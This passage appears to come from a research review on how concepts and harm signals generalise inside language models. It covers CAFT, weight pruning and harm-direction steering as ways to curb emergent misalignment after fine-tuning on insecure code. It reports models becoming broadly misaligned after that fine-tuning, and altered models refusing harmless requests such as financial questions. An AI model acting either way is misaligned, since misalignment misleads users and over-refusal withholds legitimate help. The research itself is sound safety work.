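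1. Find candidate directions, for example the principal components of the change in activations between the original model and an ordinarily fine-tuned copy.
2. Read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction, and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts. In this case some responded to text about violence, secrets or illegal activities.
3. Fine-tune the original model again while removing those directions from its activations, which also blocks the gradients along them.

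The finished model runs without any further intervention. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples of insecure code did not achieve both results, and removing random directions or the largest ones reduced misalignment less. The training data were the same with and without CAFT, so the difference in generalisation must come from the directions available to the model during training.

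CAFT removes shared directions that can carry misalignment from code into unrelated conversations. It does not try to make code more separable from other topics. Nadaf removed the persona subspace with a similar aim, but this also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so the result depends heavily on which directions are removed.

How CAFT works is less clear. Setting a component to zero changes the activations that later layers receive, which may itself push a model towards or away from misalignment. A push towards misalignment would leave less of it for the model to learn from the data. In the discussion of their post, the researchers reported testing this effect separately from the effect of blocking the gradients. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it did not reduce misalignment at all, while blocking only the gradients recovered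 most of the benefit.

Separability affects whether CAFT is possible, because if two concepts do not have separate directions, removing one will also damage the other. CAFT helped models ignore misleading cues in multiple-choice tasks, in some cases raising accuracy from near zero to near 100 per cent on test questions where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. But it failed on a task that required telling questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, two related concepts whose directions the researchers found hard to isolate.

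### Removing weights found on one kind of harm

An intervention can also target the model's weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports setting about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of them to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. When the researchers selected the weights using harmful answers from one category, such as malware, the models also gave substantially fewer harmful answers in others, such as hate speech. The researchers excluded training prompts that belonged to both categories, so overlapping examples do not explain the effect.

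They ran a similar test for emergent misalignment, removing weights before fine-tuning. Removing weights selected using one kind of bad advice usually reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another kind, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Removing random weights had no such effect. Removing the weights involved in answering harmful requests didn't either, so emergent misalignment and answering harmful requests seem to depend on different shared components.

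These results are causal evidence that the categories share something in the model's weights. But the researchers did not change the distance between the categories' activations or test whether that distance predicted the size of the effect. The altered models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a comparable result for useful skills. Setting certain internal features to zero in a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning made the model fail on over 40 per cent of selected questions from two question-answering benchmarks, all of which it had previously answered correctly. It also performed worse on tasks the researchers had not used to find the features.

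### Harm signals outside the shared direction

If a shared direction were all that mattered, the part of a harm signal specific to one category should have little influence on safety behaviour. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 11 categories of harm, they wrote 100 pairs of closely matched prompts, such as requests for a plan to grow illegal cannabis and a plan to grow tomatoes. The difference between the average activations gave a harm direction $v_c$ for the category. Pairs drawn from all the categories gave a general harm direction, which has the unit vector $\hat v_g$. They then removed the general part:

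$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

If $v_c$ were $(3, 1)$ and $\hat v_g$ were $(1, 0)$, the remainder would be $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to general harm.

Adding some of these remainders to the activations of harmless prompts made the models more likely to judge the prompts harmful. The effect was largest for hate and adult content in all three models, and the categories ranked very similarly across models (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). The remainders could also make a model refuse harmless requests, but this pattern varied more between models. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised the rate of harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0 per cent of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised the rate of harmful judgements by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1 per cent of cases.

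The reason may be that later layers convert the specific signal into the general one. When Park and colleagues added a remainder at a single layer, the activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, and by more than when they added random perpendicular directions. A low cosine between two directions at one layer therefore does not mean that they will have separate effects on the output.

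Another possibility is that general harm occupies more than one direction, so subtracting a single average direction would leave some shared harmfulness in the remainders. At the layer where the researchers added the category-specific component, the experiment changed that component but did not change the separability between categories or the shared direction. It also involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a behaviour learned on one kind of harm would spread less if the category-specific components were larger.

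### Passing a property from birds to robins

Generalisation between categories can also happen within a single prompt. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) told four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that a category had a made-up property, then asked whether another category had it too. For example, given that birds are "daxable", are robins daxable? A model could answer yes because it knows that a robin is a kind of bird, or only because robins and birds are similar.

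The models used both category membership and similarity. They gave the answer that follows from category membership in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Their tendency to answer yes also correlated with similarity scores, at 0.59 to 0.68 for scores derived from human judgements and 0.26 to 0.42 for scores derived from word meanings. These scores came from outside the models, so they do not show whether the models' own activations would have predicted the answers.

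To find the internal cause, Rodriguez and colleagues searched for a subspace of the activations that carried the judgement "B is a kind of A". They tested it by swapping its contents between prompts. For example, inserting the contents from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from no to yes. With a balanced set of examples and the human similarity scores, the best swaps produced the predicted answer 80 to 85 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower on a control task with arbitrary output words.

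Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the same subspace on pairs where similarity and membership conflict, such as a bird that is unlike most birds, or a bee, which resembles a bird but is not one. The success rate fell to 63–67 per cent. With similarity scores based on word meanings, it fell only from 86–90 per cent to 81–85 per cent. They conclude that the models' representations of membership and similarity are entangled. Some of the fall may simply be due to the models making more mistakes on these pairs. The test compares each result with the correct answer, so a subspace that faithfully carried a model's mistaken judgement would count as a failure.

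The swap changed the relation the model was using between the two categories and left the rest of the prompt's activations alone. It therefore intervened on a component that the models use for many pairs of categories. That component partly reflects how similar the categories are, so similarity can causally affect behaviour even when the logically correct answer depends only on membership.
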